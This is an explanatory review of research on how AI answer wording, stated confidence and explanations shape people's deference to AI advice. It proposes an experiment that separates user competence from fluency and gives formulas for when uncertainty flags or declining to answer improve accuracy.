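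*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured people's choices instead of their beliefs. In a quiz game, participants saw each question and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". They then either relied on the hidden answer or said they would look it up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and got none for looking it up. The openings were phrases that chatbots commonly used at the time.

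In one of the experiments, 50 people played with questions from five subjects.

| Opening phrase | Mathematics | Algebra | Philosophy | Religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderately sure | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Doubtful | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

Changing the phrase from doubtful to certain raised reliance by 75 to 83 percentage points, while changing the subject shifted it by little more than ten points at most. These figures probably overstate the phrases' effect in ordinary use, because participants had almost nothing else to go on. The electrician, by contrast, can compare the assistant's claim that her landlord has 14 days with her own guess of 30. Looking things up was also easier in the game, where participants only had to promise to do it.

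People relied on the AI somewhat more for mathematics and algebra than for the other subjects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people think of computers as good at calculating. Participants may also have relied on it more because they knew less about university algebra than about religion, but nobody tested them without the AI. The game also couldn't show whether people deferred less when they knew the answer, because participants had no way to give their own answers.

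People seemed to judge a phrase partly by how the AI usually spoke. In another experiment, two AIs used the same moderately sure phrases, but one otherwise sounded certain and the other doubtful. People relied on these phrases 52.4% of the time with the certain AI and 57.4% with the doubtful one. "I'm pretty sure" may sound like hesitation from an assistant that is normally certain.

A third experiment changed the manner of the reply without changing the stated certainty. One AI opened half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", and the other didn't. The greetings raised reliance by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The paper's summary reports that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. But that figure compares people with different opinions of the AI, and the researchers didn't assign those opinions, so it doesn't measure the effect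 of the greetings.

### Simulated users

Testing every new phrase on people is slow, so some researchers want to use language models instead. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated the five-subject experiment with several models in the role of the user. The models received the question and the opening phrase, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

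None of the models relied on the AI at rates close to people's. The closest model differed from people by an average of 20 percentage points, and one called Mistral Small differed by 22.5. When the AI sounded certain about law, for instance, people relied on it 83% of the time and Mistral Small 33%. Another model looked up every answer. Mistral Small was also off by an average of 8.3 points on the differences between subjects, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have been off by only 4.6.

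These failures don't cast doubt on the human results, because the models' choices are not a second sample of human choices. A closer match wouldn't have shown why people relied on the AI. Wang and Hu didn't measure which questions the models could answer without help, so the results can't link reliance to competence even for the simulated users.

Their analysis is more useful for checking how much the original data can show. Of the 30 possible comparisons between two subjects with the same kind of phrase, they estimate that only eight show a difference clearly larger than chance would produce. All eight compare mathematics or algebra with one of the other three subjects, and none involves phrases of certainty. The estimate is rough because they didn't have each participant's choices and had to treat every choice as independent.

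Wang and Hu also raised a question for future experiments with people. In the original game, an AI that specialized in law answered only law questions. People might therefore have responded to the AI's advertised specialty, to the questions themselves, or to the combination, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities. Wang and Hu mixed the specialties and the questions, and found that Mistral Small relied on certain-sounding answers 13.3 points more when the specialty matched the question.

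### Changing the style and keeping the content

A clean test of how smooth wording alone affects deference would present the same answer, reasons and stated certainty in both easy and awkward prose. The closest recent experiments each change something else as well.

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), some people read original texts about artificial sweeteners, and others read versions that had passed from one AI to another about a hundred times. Readers found the rewritten texts more credible and convincing, whether the original was cautious or assertive. But the rewriting made cautious wording more assertive, so readers may have responded to the added certainty. Readers' intentions to act on the texts didn't rise in proportion to how credible they found them.

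*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied whether a chatbot was warm and whether it tailored its answers to the user. The researchers also scored each answer with a standard formula for reading ease. Neither reading ease nor length predicted how much the chatbot persuaded people, which agrees with the earlier finding that length and complexity are not enough to persuade on their own. This result may not count against the fluency account, because reading ease changed along with warmth and tailoring, so the study couldn't isolate its effect. The answers, which all came from a chatbot, may also have been easy enough to read that small differences hardly mattered.

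Ratings of trust can also change when behaviour doesn't. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that set out the claims in an AI's answers to questions about research papers, along with the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The study was small and participants were short of time, so it may have missed a modest change. Still, researchers testing whether smooth prose causes deference need to record what people do with an answer as well as how credible they find it.

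### Whether an effect of wording rules out competence

Even if how an answer sounds affects whether people defer, these experiments don't show that people's own knowledge matters little. Suppose a researcher tests only questions about deposits and finds that reasons raise the switch rate from 40% to 60%. At least three different patterns would produce this result.

| What affects switching | Cable, answer only | Cable, with reasons | Deposit, answer only | Deposit, with reasons |
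|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Wording and competence | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Wording, but only where competence is low | 10% | 10% | 40% | 60% |

The first pattern fits the fluency account. In the second, people defer more where they know less, and wording increases deference by the same amount everywhere. In the third, wording matters only because people lack the knowledge to judge the content. An experiment restricted to deposits can't distinguish these patterns. The experiment with Theta can't either, because it used only hard questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people who know more about a subject might engage with the reasons differently. An experiment would need to vary both the explanations and the difficulty of the decision to distinguish the patterns.

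Finding that people defer more to answers that give reasons also doesn't show that they are responding to superficial features, since reasons can be evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the assistant is right on 70% of tenancy questions, and cites a specific rule with 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An answer is then 82% likely to be right if it cites a rule and 44% likely if it doesn't. The electrician would be sensible to defer more to the answers that cite a rule, even before she looks the rule up. If the assistant cited a rule with every answer, right or wrong, she couldn't use the presence of a citation to judge which answers were right.

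In the experiment with Theta, the presence of reasons was no evidence that an answer was right, because the researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, and right and wrong answers came with reasons equally often. But the quality of the reasons was some evidence, since the contradictions appeared in three of the twelve defences of wrong answers and in none of the twelve defences of right ones.

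Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting the model's actual decision process. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine treated its replies as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. For the electrician, it matters more in practice whether the stated rule exists and applies to her tenancy.

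She is better placed to answer that kind of question about cables. If the assistant justifies its cable size with a faulty calculation, she may spot the fault and trust the answer less than if it had given only the figure. An equally faulty reason for an answer about deposits may make her trust that answer more. Detailed explanations could therefore increase deference to wrong answers where people know little and reduce it where they know a lot. If so, an average over both subjects might show hardly any effect.

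## An experiment that separates weakness from fluency

An experiment could vary both wording and knowledge by showing the electrician smoothly and plainly worded answers about both wiring and tenancy, and recording how often she gives up her own answer. The weakness account predicts that only the subject will affect how often she does this, while the fluency account predicts that only the wording will. Subject and wording could also both matter, with wording having the most effect where users cannot judge the content.

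### The closest existing experiment

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, came close to this test. They had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI's guess appeared above each biography, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that guess.

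The experiment focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Each participant first classified nine of these without the AI, then saw its guesses for the other five, mixed in with 14 biographies that it got right. Zhang and colleagues used the unaided answers to score how hard each biography was. A score of 0 meant that everyone chose the same profession, and a score of 1 meant that people agreed no more than if they had guessed at random. If 84% of people chose the same profession, the score was 0.2, and if 52% did, it was 0.6.

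People agreed with the AI's wrong guesses more often on harder biographies. On easy ones, people who saw highlights agreed with wrong guesses less often than people who didn't. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared on the hardest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use an explanation to check an AI only when they could have worked out the answer themselves.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. The effect of highlights on agreement did depend on difficulty (p = 0.039), but the corresponding result for accuracy could easily have been chance (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also compared answers given with and without the AI's guess, separately for easy, medium and hard biographies. The AI's influence did not differ significantly between people with and without highlights at any difficulty level. With five wrong guesses per person,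 the experiment yielded only about 1,000 answers.

It also tested highlights rather than fluency. Highlights show which words influenced the AI, so unlike smoother prose, they are evidence about how it reached its guess. Someone who sees that the AI gave a lot of weight to "university" may realize that it has mistaken a surgeon who teaches for a professor.

The measure of difficulty is also an imperfect measure of competence, because it is the same for everyone and counts a biography as easy if nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer. Participants didn't answer on their own before seeing the AI's guess, so agreeing with it wasn't always deference. Zhang and colleagues also didn't tell them how accurate the AI was, so they had to judge for themselves when to trust it.

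Chen and colleagues did test written explanations in their comparison of tutors and non-tutors. Some versions of the AI's advice included a written explanation, highlights or both. Written explanations increased overreliance, while highlights made no clear difference. Tutors were significantly less prone to overreliance than non-tutors when they saw only the AI's verdict, but the difference was not significant when they saw a written explanation without highlights. Perhaps written explanations persuade people who would otherwise trust their own judgment. But these results don't show that the two gaps reliably differ, and the tutors were no better at the task than the non-tutors.

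### The design

A better experiment would start with people who are strong in one subject and weak in another, rather than compare experts in one field with novices in a different one. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts on an art task, and from 51% to 44% among dermatology professionals on a task in their own field. Expertise may have protected the professionals, but the paper treats the comparison as only descriptive because both the tasks and the people differed.

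Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting electricians and housing advisers and asking both groups about wiring and tenancy. Each question would then be in one group's strong field and the other's weak field. If the AI's advice on one question were unusually convincing, it would affect both sides of the comparison.

About a week before the main experiment, everyone would take a pre-test in both subjects, with different questions. An item response model, fitted separately for each subject, would then estimate each person's chance of answering each question correctly without the AI.

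The researchers would write two versions of each piece of advice. The smooth version might read, "Use 10 mm² cable, because a thinner one would lose too much voltage over sixty metres." The plain version might read, "Cable: 10 mm². Reason: sixty metres, thinner cable, voltage loss over that length too great." Both give the same figure and reason with the same certainty, at about the same length. The plain version has to be clumsy but clear, or people might reject it because they can't tell what it recommends. A separate group of readers should therefore rate how easy each version is to read and answer questions about its content.

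Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, prepared their texts in a similar way. They rewrote short summaries of 20 companies' results in a positive, a neutral and a negative tone, checked that they had not changed or added any facts, and counted positive and negative words to confirm that the tone had changed as intended. Colombatto and colleagues came closer to testing fluency by randomly giving people the AI's advice in bullet points or full prose, but did not report the results of that comparison.

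The two versions of the cable advice would test only ease of reading, so the researchers should vary detail and an assured tone separately.

For each participant, the researchers would randomly choose which questions came with smooth advice and which with wrong advice. The AI would be right on three-quarters of the questions in each combination of subject and wording. Smooth advice would then be no more likely to be right than plain advice, so participants would have no good reason to prefer it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes an experiment that also fixed the proportion, with correct advice on four of every six logic problems and misleading advice on the other two.

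Every participant should know that the AI is right 75% of the time in both subjects. Otherwise, the electrician might defer to it more on tenancy because they assume it is more accurate on law than on wiring. Stated accuracy affects how often people defer to an AI. Takayanagi and colleagues had 121 people predict whether share prices would rise or fall, and told them on each prediction that the AI's accuracy was either 51% or 80%, chosen at random. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 27% of the time if the stated accuracy was 51%, and 36% of the time if it was 80%.

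People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy can also affect how confident it seems. In an experiment reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still judged the first to be more confident. If users expect an AI to be better at law than at other subjects, its legal answers may seem more confident to them even when they are worded no more confidently.

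Each question would follow the judge-advisor design. Participants should rate their confidence in their first answer before seeing the advice, because Colombatto and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to see an AI's advice became more confident in themselves. Participants shouldn't learn which answers were right until the end, when the researchers would have to correct all the wrong advice, especially the advice about wiring.

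Answering first probably makes people more resistant to advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes an experiment in which people made a judgment before seeing the AI's. Those who then correctly switched to its answer were no more confident than people who had made a mistake. The paper interprets this as scepticism of advice that contradicted them. Switch rates in the proposed experiment may therefore be lower than in everyday use, so the differences between subjects and wordings will be more informative than the rates themselves.

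### What each account predicts

The analysis would use only the questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. A regression would then estimate how competence and wording affect the chance of switching:

logit P(switch) = b0 + b1·competence + b2·fluency + b3·(competence × fluency) + person effect + question effect

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the chance of switching is 60%, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The person effect accounts for people who switch readily whatever the question, and the question effect accounts for advice that persuades nearly everyone. The model also needs a term for whether the advice was right, because the AI will be wrong more often when people disagree with it in their strong field than in their weak one.

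The coefficients are easiest to read if competence is 0 in a person's weak field and 1 in their strong field, and fluency is 0 for plain wording and 1 for smooth. With this coding, b1 is the difference between the strong field and the weak one when the wording is plain, b2 is the effect of smooth wording in the weak field, and b3 is how much that effect changes in the strong field. The final analysis would use the pre-test estimates of competence instead of 0 and 1.

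The switch rates in this table are invented to illustrate the accounts.

| Account | Weak field, plain | Weak field, smooth | Strong field, plain | Strong field, smooth | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluency | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Both, separately | 50% | 60% | 20% | 27% | −1.39 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Mixed | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% | −1.39 | 0.41 | −0.41 |
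| General belief in the AI | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the electrician switches in half of her disagreements about tenancy and a fifth of those about wiring, regardless of wording, the weakness account is right. If smooth wording raises her switch rate from 50% to 60% in both subjects, the fluency account is right. Someone who simply believes the AI is good at everything would switch equally often in all four cases.

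The third and fourth rows differ only in the switch rate for smooth wording in the strong field, which is 27% in the third row and 20% in the fourth. In the third row, smooth wording multiplies the odds of switching by 1.5 in both fields. This raises the switch rate by ten percentage points in the weak field and seven in the strong field, because the same change in odds makes less difference to a low percentage. A researcher who looked only at percentage points might think this supports the mixed account, even though b3 is zero. The study should therefore report both the switch rates and the coefficients.

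Smooth wording could even raise switching in one field and lower it in the other. Wolczynski and colleagues found that their selective AI had opposite effects on people who rated their own expertise high and low. They argue that their favourable description of the AI can't explain this result, because everyone who used it read the same description, which should have made them all more willing to accept advice. Similarly, participants in the proposed experiment might notice the changes in style and guess what the researchers wanted, but this would probably affect switching in the same direction in both fields, so it would be unlikely to explain opposite effects.

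A coefficient that isn't significantly different from zero doesn't refute an account. If the effect of smooth wording in the weak field could plausibly be anything from −10 to +15 percentage points, the experiment hasn't settled the matter. A plausible range of only −2 to +3 would mean the fluency account is wrong for most practical purposes, at least for ease of reading. The researchers should decide before collecting data what size of effect would be too small to matter.

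### How many people it needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in the switch rate from 50% to 60% in one field. By convention, they might accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of disagreements they need with each wording is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 0.5 and p₂ at 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 disagreements, not participants or questions.

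Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a single difference because it compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty. To detect that smooth wording raises switching by ten points more in one field than in the other, the experiment needs about 770 disagreements in each of the four combinations of field and wording, or about 3,080 in total. This assumes switch rates near 50%, where answers vary most, but the actual rates could be well away from that. Takayanagi and colleagues found an overall switch rate of 32%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, though those adoption figures include people who may have already agreed with it.

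Telling the last two kinds of combined account apart takes even more disagreements. With the invented rates in the table, detecting a b3 of −0.41 would take about 990 per combination, because low switch rates give less information about odds.

This estimate of the number of participants assumes that each question has four options, that people are right 85% of the time in their strong field and 40% in their weak one, and that the AI is right 75% of the time. If wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, people will disagree with the AI on about 35% of questions in their strong field and 65% in their weak one. Sixteen strong-field questions and eight weak-field questions with each wording would then produce just over five disagreements per person for each combination of field and wording. Each person would answer 48 questions in all, and 200 people would supply enough disagreements.

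The calculation treats every answer as independent, but five answers from one person provide less information than five answers from different people. If each of the four combinations had different participants, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the sample would have to be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, or 360 people. The experiment probably needs fewer, because each participant sees all four combinations and differences in people's general readiness to switch largely cancel out. Differences in how strongly the wording affects each person would remain, so the researchers should simulate the whole experiment before fixing the number of participants.

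They also need many questions. With only 14 biographies, a few odd questions could be responsible for the result, and adding participants would do little to fix that. If each participant got a random selection from a bank of a hundred or more questions per subject, the result would be much more likely to hold for other questions.

### Changing knowledge or confidence at random

Even this experiment would randomize the wording and the advice but not what people know. The electrician may stick to her answers about wiring because her reputation depends on them, rather than because she knows the subject. To test whether knowledge reduces deference, researchers would have to change how much people know.

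Researchers could recruit people who know little about either subject, then teach a random half about tenancy and the other half about wiring. Both groups would spend the same time in lessons, take another test and then go through the main experiment. The weakness account predicts that each group will switch less often on the subject it has studied, while the fluency account predicts no difference. The effect may be modest, because a short course can teach only so much. In the invented figures, a 45-point difference in accuracy goes with a 30-point difference in switching, so lessons that raised accuracy by 20 points might lower switching by about 13.

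In the experiment in *Knowing About Knowing*, some participants first worked through four logic problems, saw whether they had been right, and read why the correct answer was better than the one they had chosen. This training could have improved their skill, or just lowered their opinion of it. *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that building financial knowledge into an AI's explanations helped non-experts make better investment decisions and judge the AI better. But they received that knowledge along with the AI's advice, so the result doesn't show what people would do if they had learned the subject beforehand.

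To separate the two, another part of the experiment would change participants' self-confidence but not their skill. After the pre-test, the researchers could tell some participants how they had done on its hardest questions and others how they had done on its easiest. Both reports would be true, and neither would teach participants anything about cables. If those told about the hardest questions then switched answers more often, and their first answers were no less accurate than the other group's, lower confidence would be the likely cause.

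It seems to be easier to lower people's confidence than to raise it. *Thinking without knowing* describes a blackjack strategy experiment that used feedback to change people's confidence. The feedback changed how much risk people took and how much information they looked for, but mostly by making some of them less confident. The group whose confidence it was meant to raise ended up much like people who had received no feedback. The proposed experiment should therefore include a group that gets no feedback on its results.

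Researchers can also try to find two tasks on which people are equally accurate but not equally confident. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) showed people eight coloured shapes and asked whether their average colour was closer to red or blue. People tend to feel less sure when the colours are very mixed than when the average is close to the boundary, even if they are right equally often. Desender and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people asked for more information when they felt less sure, though they were no less accurate. In the 2019 experiment, however, accuracy differed slightly between the two kinds of display and confidence didn't differ significantly, so researchers who use this method need to check both measures every time.

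Most studies that link confidence to reliance on AI have measured confidence without trying to change it. The first study in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), for instance, deliberately did this to observe people's natural behavior. Takayanagi and colleagues randomly assigned the tone of each company summary and found that positive and negative versions made people more confident in their predictions than neutral ones did. They also found that people switched to the AI's answer in 42% of disagreements when they were less confident than average and in 23% when they were more confident. But they didn't test whether the confidence produced by a change of tone affected switching.

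Their estimate that shaping confidence could improve performance by nearly 50% comes from comparing how often confident and unconfident people accepted correct advice (28% and 41%). It assumes that confident people would behave like unconfident ones if something lowered their confidence. The improvement is a relative increase in the acceptance of correct advice, not in the number of correct answers.

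The confidence measure may also have strengthened the link. Participants moved a slider between −100, for a certain fall in the share price, and 100, for a certain rise. Their confidence was the distance from zero, and they counted as switching if their second setting was on the other side of zero. If the AI's advice moved everyone's slider 30 points toward the other side, someone who started at 10 would switch but someone who started at 90 would not. A separate confidence rating would avoid this problem, and a group that answered twice without advice would show how often people cross zero by chance.

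The lessons and the feedback together would show whether lack of knowledge or low confidence makes people defer. If lower confidence alone makes people switch answers, the weakness account works through people's beliefs about their own ability. If the lessons lead people to reject more wrong advice without raising their confidence, knowledge must be helping them judge the content, as the mixed account assumes.

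### Making answers cheaper to check

People who defer to save effort should defer less when checking takes less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes, which require patience but no special knowledge. In their first study, 340 people chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the highlighted line could spot the mistake.

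Without a highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions only on the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work. In a second study, another 170 people got the route in words, such as "left, up, right", which were tedious to follow. They accepted more wrong suggestions on medium and hard mazes than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no route.

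Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, since their highlights helped only on easy biographies. They point out that the tasks in the two experiments were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a long time, but anyone can find its one correct exit with enough effort. A hard biography fits more than one profession, and rereading it may not settle which is right. The electrician's cable calculation resembles the maze. The question of whether a stained carpet counts as fair wear and tear may be more like the biography, at least for someone who has never dealt with such a dispute.

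The proposed experiment could vary effort without changing what people can find out. Everyone would have the same reference documents, but a random half would see a link beside the AI's answer that opens the relevant page, while the other half would have to search for it. If people defer to save effort, the link should reduce switching to wrong advice, but not to right advice, in both subjects, wherever people can understand what they find. If lack of knowledge is the main cause, the link should help the electrician more with cables than with deposits, because she may not know how to apply a deposit rule even after reading it. If people use smooth wording as a substitute for checking, the wording should influence those with the link less.

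The researchers should record who opens the documents and for how long, rather than rely on asking people afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 91 participants reported how much they had thought about the AI's wrong guesses. Their answers hardly varied with the difficulty of the biographies, although difficulty had a large effect on how often people agreed with the AI.

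## Calculating where a flag would improve answers

Where an uncertainty flag would improve people's answers depends on how accurate their fallback is, as well as on how often they defer.

### The gain from a flag

Take a group of flagged questions. Let a be the share of them that the AI answers correctly, h the share that the user's fallback would get right, and d the user's deference, measured by the switch rate. The user's accuracy is then:

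accuracy = d·a + (1 − d)·h

If the flag lowers deference from d0 to d1, accuracy changes by:

gain = (d0 − d1)(h − a)

Suppose the AI is right on 45 of 100 flagged questions, the electrician would be right on 60 by herself, and the flag reduces how often she defers from 50% to 25%. Her score rises by 3.75 points, from 52.5 to 56.25.

The size of the drop in deference affects how much a flag changes accuracy, but whether it helps or harms depends only on the difference between h and a. If the two are equal, the flag doesn't change accuracy, however strongly people react to it. Guo and colleagues similarly note in their 2024 framework that if a person and an AI are equally uninformative, every level of reliance gives the same poor result.

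Both accuracies have to be measured on the flagged questions. The electrician may be right about 95% of cables in general, but the assistant may mainly flag unusual runs that she would also find hard. If she is right about only 70% of those, a calculation that uses 95% will overstate how much the flag would help.

### An example with three kinds of question

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the AI is right on 45% of its flagged answers, whatever the subject. On their own, users are right on 85% of their strong questions, 60% of their middling ones and 25% of their weak ones. The flag halves how often users defer to the AI, and those who stop deferring use their own answer.

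| Questions | Own accuracy | Deference before flag, weakness account | Gain | Deference before flag, fluency account | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.85 | 0.1 | +0.02 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.5 | +0.0375 | 0.5 | +0.0375 |
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

If the weakness account is right, the flag does the most harm where people defer most. On weak questions, it leads 45 of every 100 users to swap an answer with a 45% chance of being right for one with a 25% chance. On strong questions, each person who stops deferring gains 40 percentage points, but hardly anyone defers on them. If the fluency account is right, five times as many people stop deferring on strong questions, so the total gain there is five times as large.

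The two accounts agree about which flags help and which do harm, but differ on the size of the effects. That difference can decide whether flagging every doubtful answer is worthwhile. With equal numbers of strong, middling and weak questions, flagging them all would lower average accuracy by about one point on the weakness account and raise it by about three on the fluency account.

Now suppose users can also check an answer, and that checking finds the right one 80% of the time. People who stop deferring to the AI check when their knowledge is middling or weak. When their knowledge is strong, they still use their own answer because it is right more than 80% of the time.

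| Questions | Fallback accuracy | Gain, weakness account | Gain, fluency account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.85 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Middling | 0.80 | +0.0875 | +0.0875 |
| Weak | 0.80 | +0.1575 | +0.0875 |

On the weakness account, a good fallback, such as a link to the official rule on deposits, makes weak questions the best place for a flag instead of the worst. People defer to the AI as much as before, but when they see a flag, they can use the fallback instead of guessing. A flag on a weak question therefore helps only if it comes with a good fallback.

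On weak questions, people who stop deferring to the AI do better than it on average once more than about 36% of them use the link to check instead of guessing. That share may be hard to reach. In the experiment with the AI called Theta, most participants never clicked on a source, although the experiment didn't warn them about particular answers.

Checking also takes time. People who check instead of deferring are 35 percentage points more likely to be right, so about three checks produce one extra correct answer. That would be worthwhile for the electrician if each check took two minutes and a mistake could cost her the deposit, but not if she was only curious.

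The formula also leaves out people who were already ignoring the AI. If the flag leads some of them to check a wrong guess, their answers improve too.

### When people can tell good answers from bad

The formula assumes that, within each group of questions, people are equally likely to defer whether the AI is right or wrong. Without this assumption, how often people defer doesn't determine their accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example that amounts to people following two-thirds of the answers from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they reject only wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

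A more general formula uses separate switch rates, H when the AI is right and F when it is wrong. For two-option questions:

gain = (F0 − F1)·P(AI wrong, user right) − (H0 − H1)·P(AI right, user wrong)

The first part counts the right answers that people keep because of the flag, and the second counts the corrections they miss because of it. If the flag lowers both rates by the same amount, the formula reduces to the simpler one.

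Using separate switch rates for right and wrong advice can change the result a lot. Suppose that on the middling questions people switch to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, as in Berger and colleagues' data, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Out of 100 questions, only the user would be right on 33 and only the AI on 18. A flag that halves both switch rates preserves 3.3 right answers but prevents 3.1 corrections, so accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. The simpler formula, which uses the average switch rate of 25%, predicts a gain of 1.9 points.

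A flag could also make people read more carefully instead of rejecting every flagged answer. If it halved how often people switch to wrong advice without changing how often they switch to right advice, the gain would be 3.3 points.

Guo and colleagues separate these two ways of falling short of the best possible score. They calculate what an ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI as often as real people do, but could choose when. The reliance loss is the gap between this score and the best possible one, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Any further drop to people's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. The simple formula cannot show whether a flag helps people choose better when to follow the AI within a group of questions.

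To test the assumption, researchers could show the flag to a random half of users and measure H and F in both halves. If people don't give a first answer, they could estimate the rates from a control group, as Berger and colleagues did for some studies. But that method counts acceptance as zero whenever people move away from the AI's answer. A strong flag might well make people do that, so a study of flags should keep the negative values.

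### Declining to answer

Sometimes the best fallback is not to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and no answer scores 0. Deferring then earns an average of a − L(1 − a), which is less than zero when:

a < L / (1 + L)

The same threshold applies to any other source of an answer. The table shows each choice's average score on the weak questions in the example. Declining always scores zero.

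| Cost of a mistake (L) | Accuracy needed to beat declining | Defer to the AI (45%) | Use own hunch (25%) | Check (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.20 | −2.00 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.50 | −6.50 | −1.00 |

If a wrong answer does no harm, guessing is always better than saying nothing. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the electrician should decline to answer rather than accept the AI's flagged answer or trust her hunch. If it does nine times as much harm, even the check isn't reliable enough for her to answer. A cable that is too thin could start a fire, so she would be sensible to leave that question open until she was nearly certain, whereas a wrong guess about the deposit may lead only to an awkward email.

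*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing language models. The test would instruct a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and would deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gets its best expected score by always guessing.

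Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but according to the paper this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A company that flags answers faces the same difficulty, since it seldom knows whether someone asking about cable is about to install it or is only curious.

Developers also use this kind of scoring to train models to decline. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one method, TruthRL, that makes the penalty equal to the reward, and another, Reinforced Hesitation, that trains a separate model for each penalty. Users can't defer to a model that declines, so in the example, declining would produce twice the gain or loss of a flag that halves deference. On the weakness account, accuracy would fall by 18 points on weak questions where users have only a hunch, unless users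 declined too. They may be reluctant to, because the people Marcoccia and colleagues tested rarely declined when an AI was available, even with L set at 1.

### How people use an AI's probabilities

These examples assume that researchers know how much a flag reduces deference. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) don't need to estimate deference because they measure how accurate people are after seeing the AI's confidence.

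The method applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. It uses a function V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it probability x of being true. The AI has to be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. It will then be right 70% of the time if it answers "true" to those statements, and 80% of the time if it answers "false" to statements it rates at 20%. People improve on the AI's own accuracy where V(x) is higher, and would do better to copy the AI where V(x) is lower.

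The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x. A stated 70% must have the same effect however it is worded, and whether the AI rated every statement at 70% or rated half at 50% and half at 90% and reported the average. If this holds, researchers can measure V once and use it to predict the results of any scheme for showing, hiding or blurring the AI's probabilities.

In July 2024, the researchers had 1,501 American adults check 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of about 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that a statement was true, could search the web, and then gave their own probability with a slider. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities improved their chances in a lottery. They classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3%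 they would have got by copying the AI.

Despite that similarity, the results differed greatly between statements. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, and so was no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. But they gave the AI's ratings too little weight when those ratings were most useful. When it rated a statement below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by following it.

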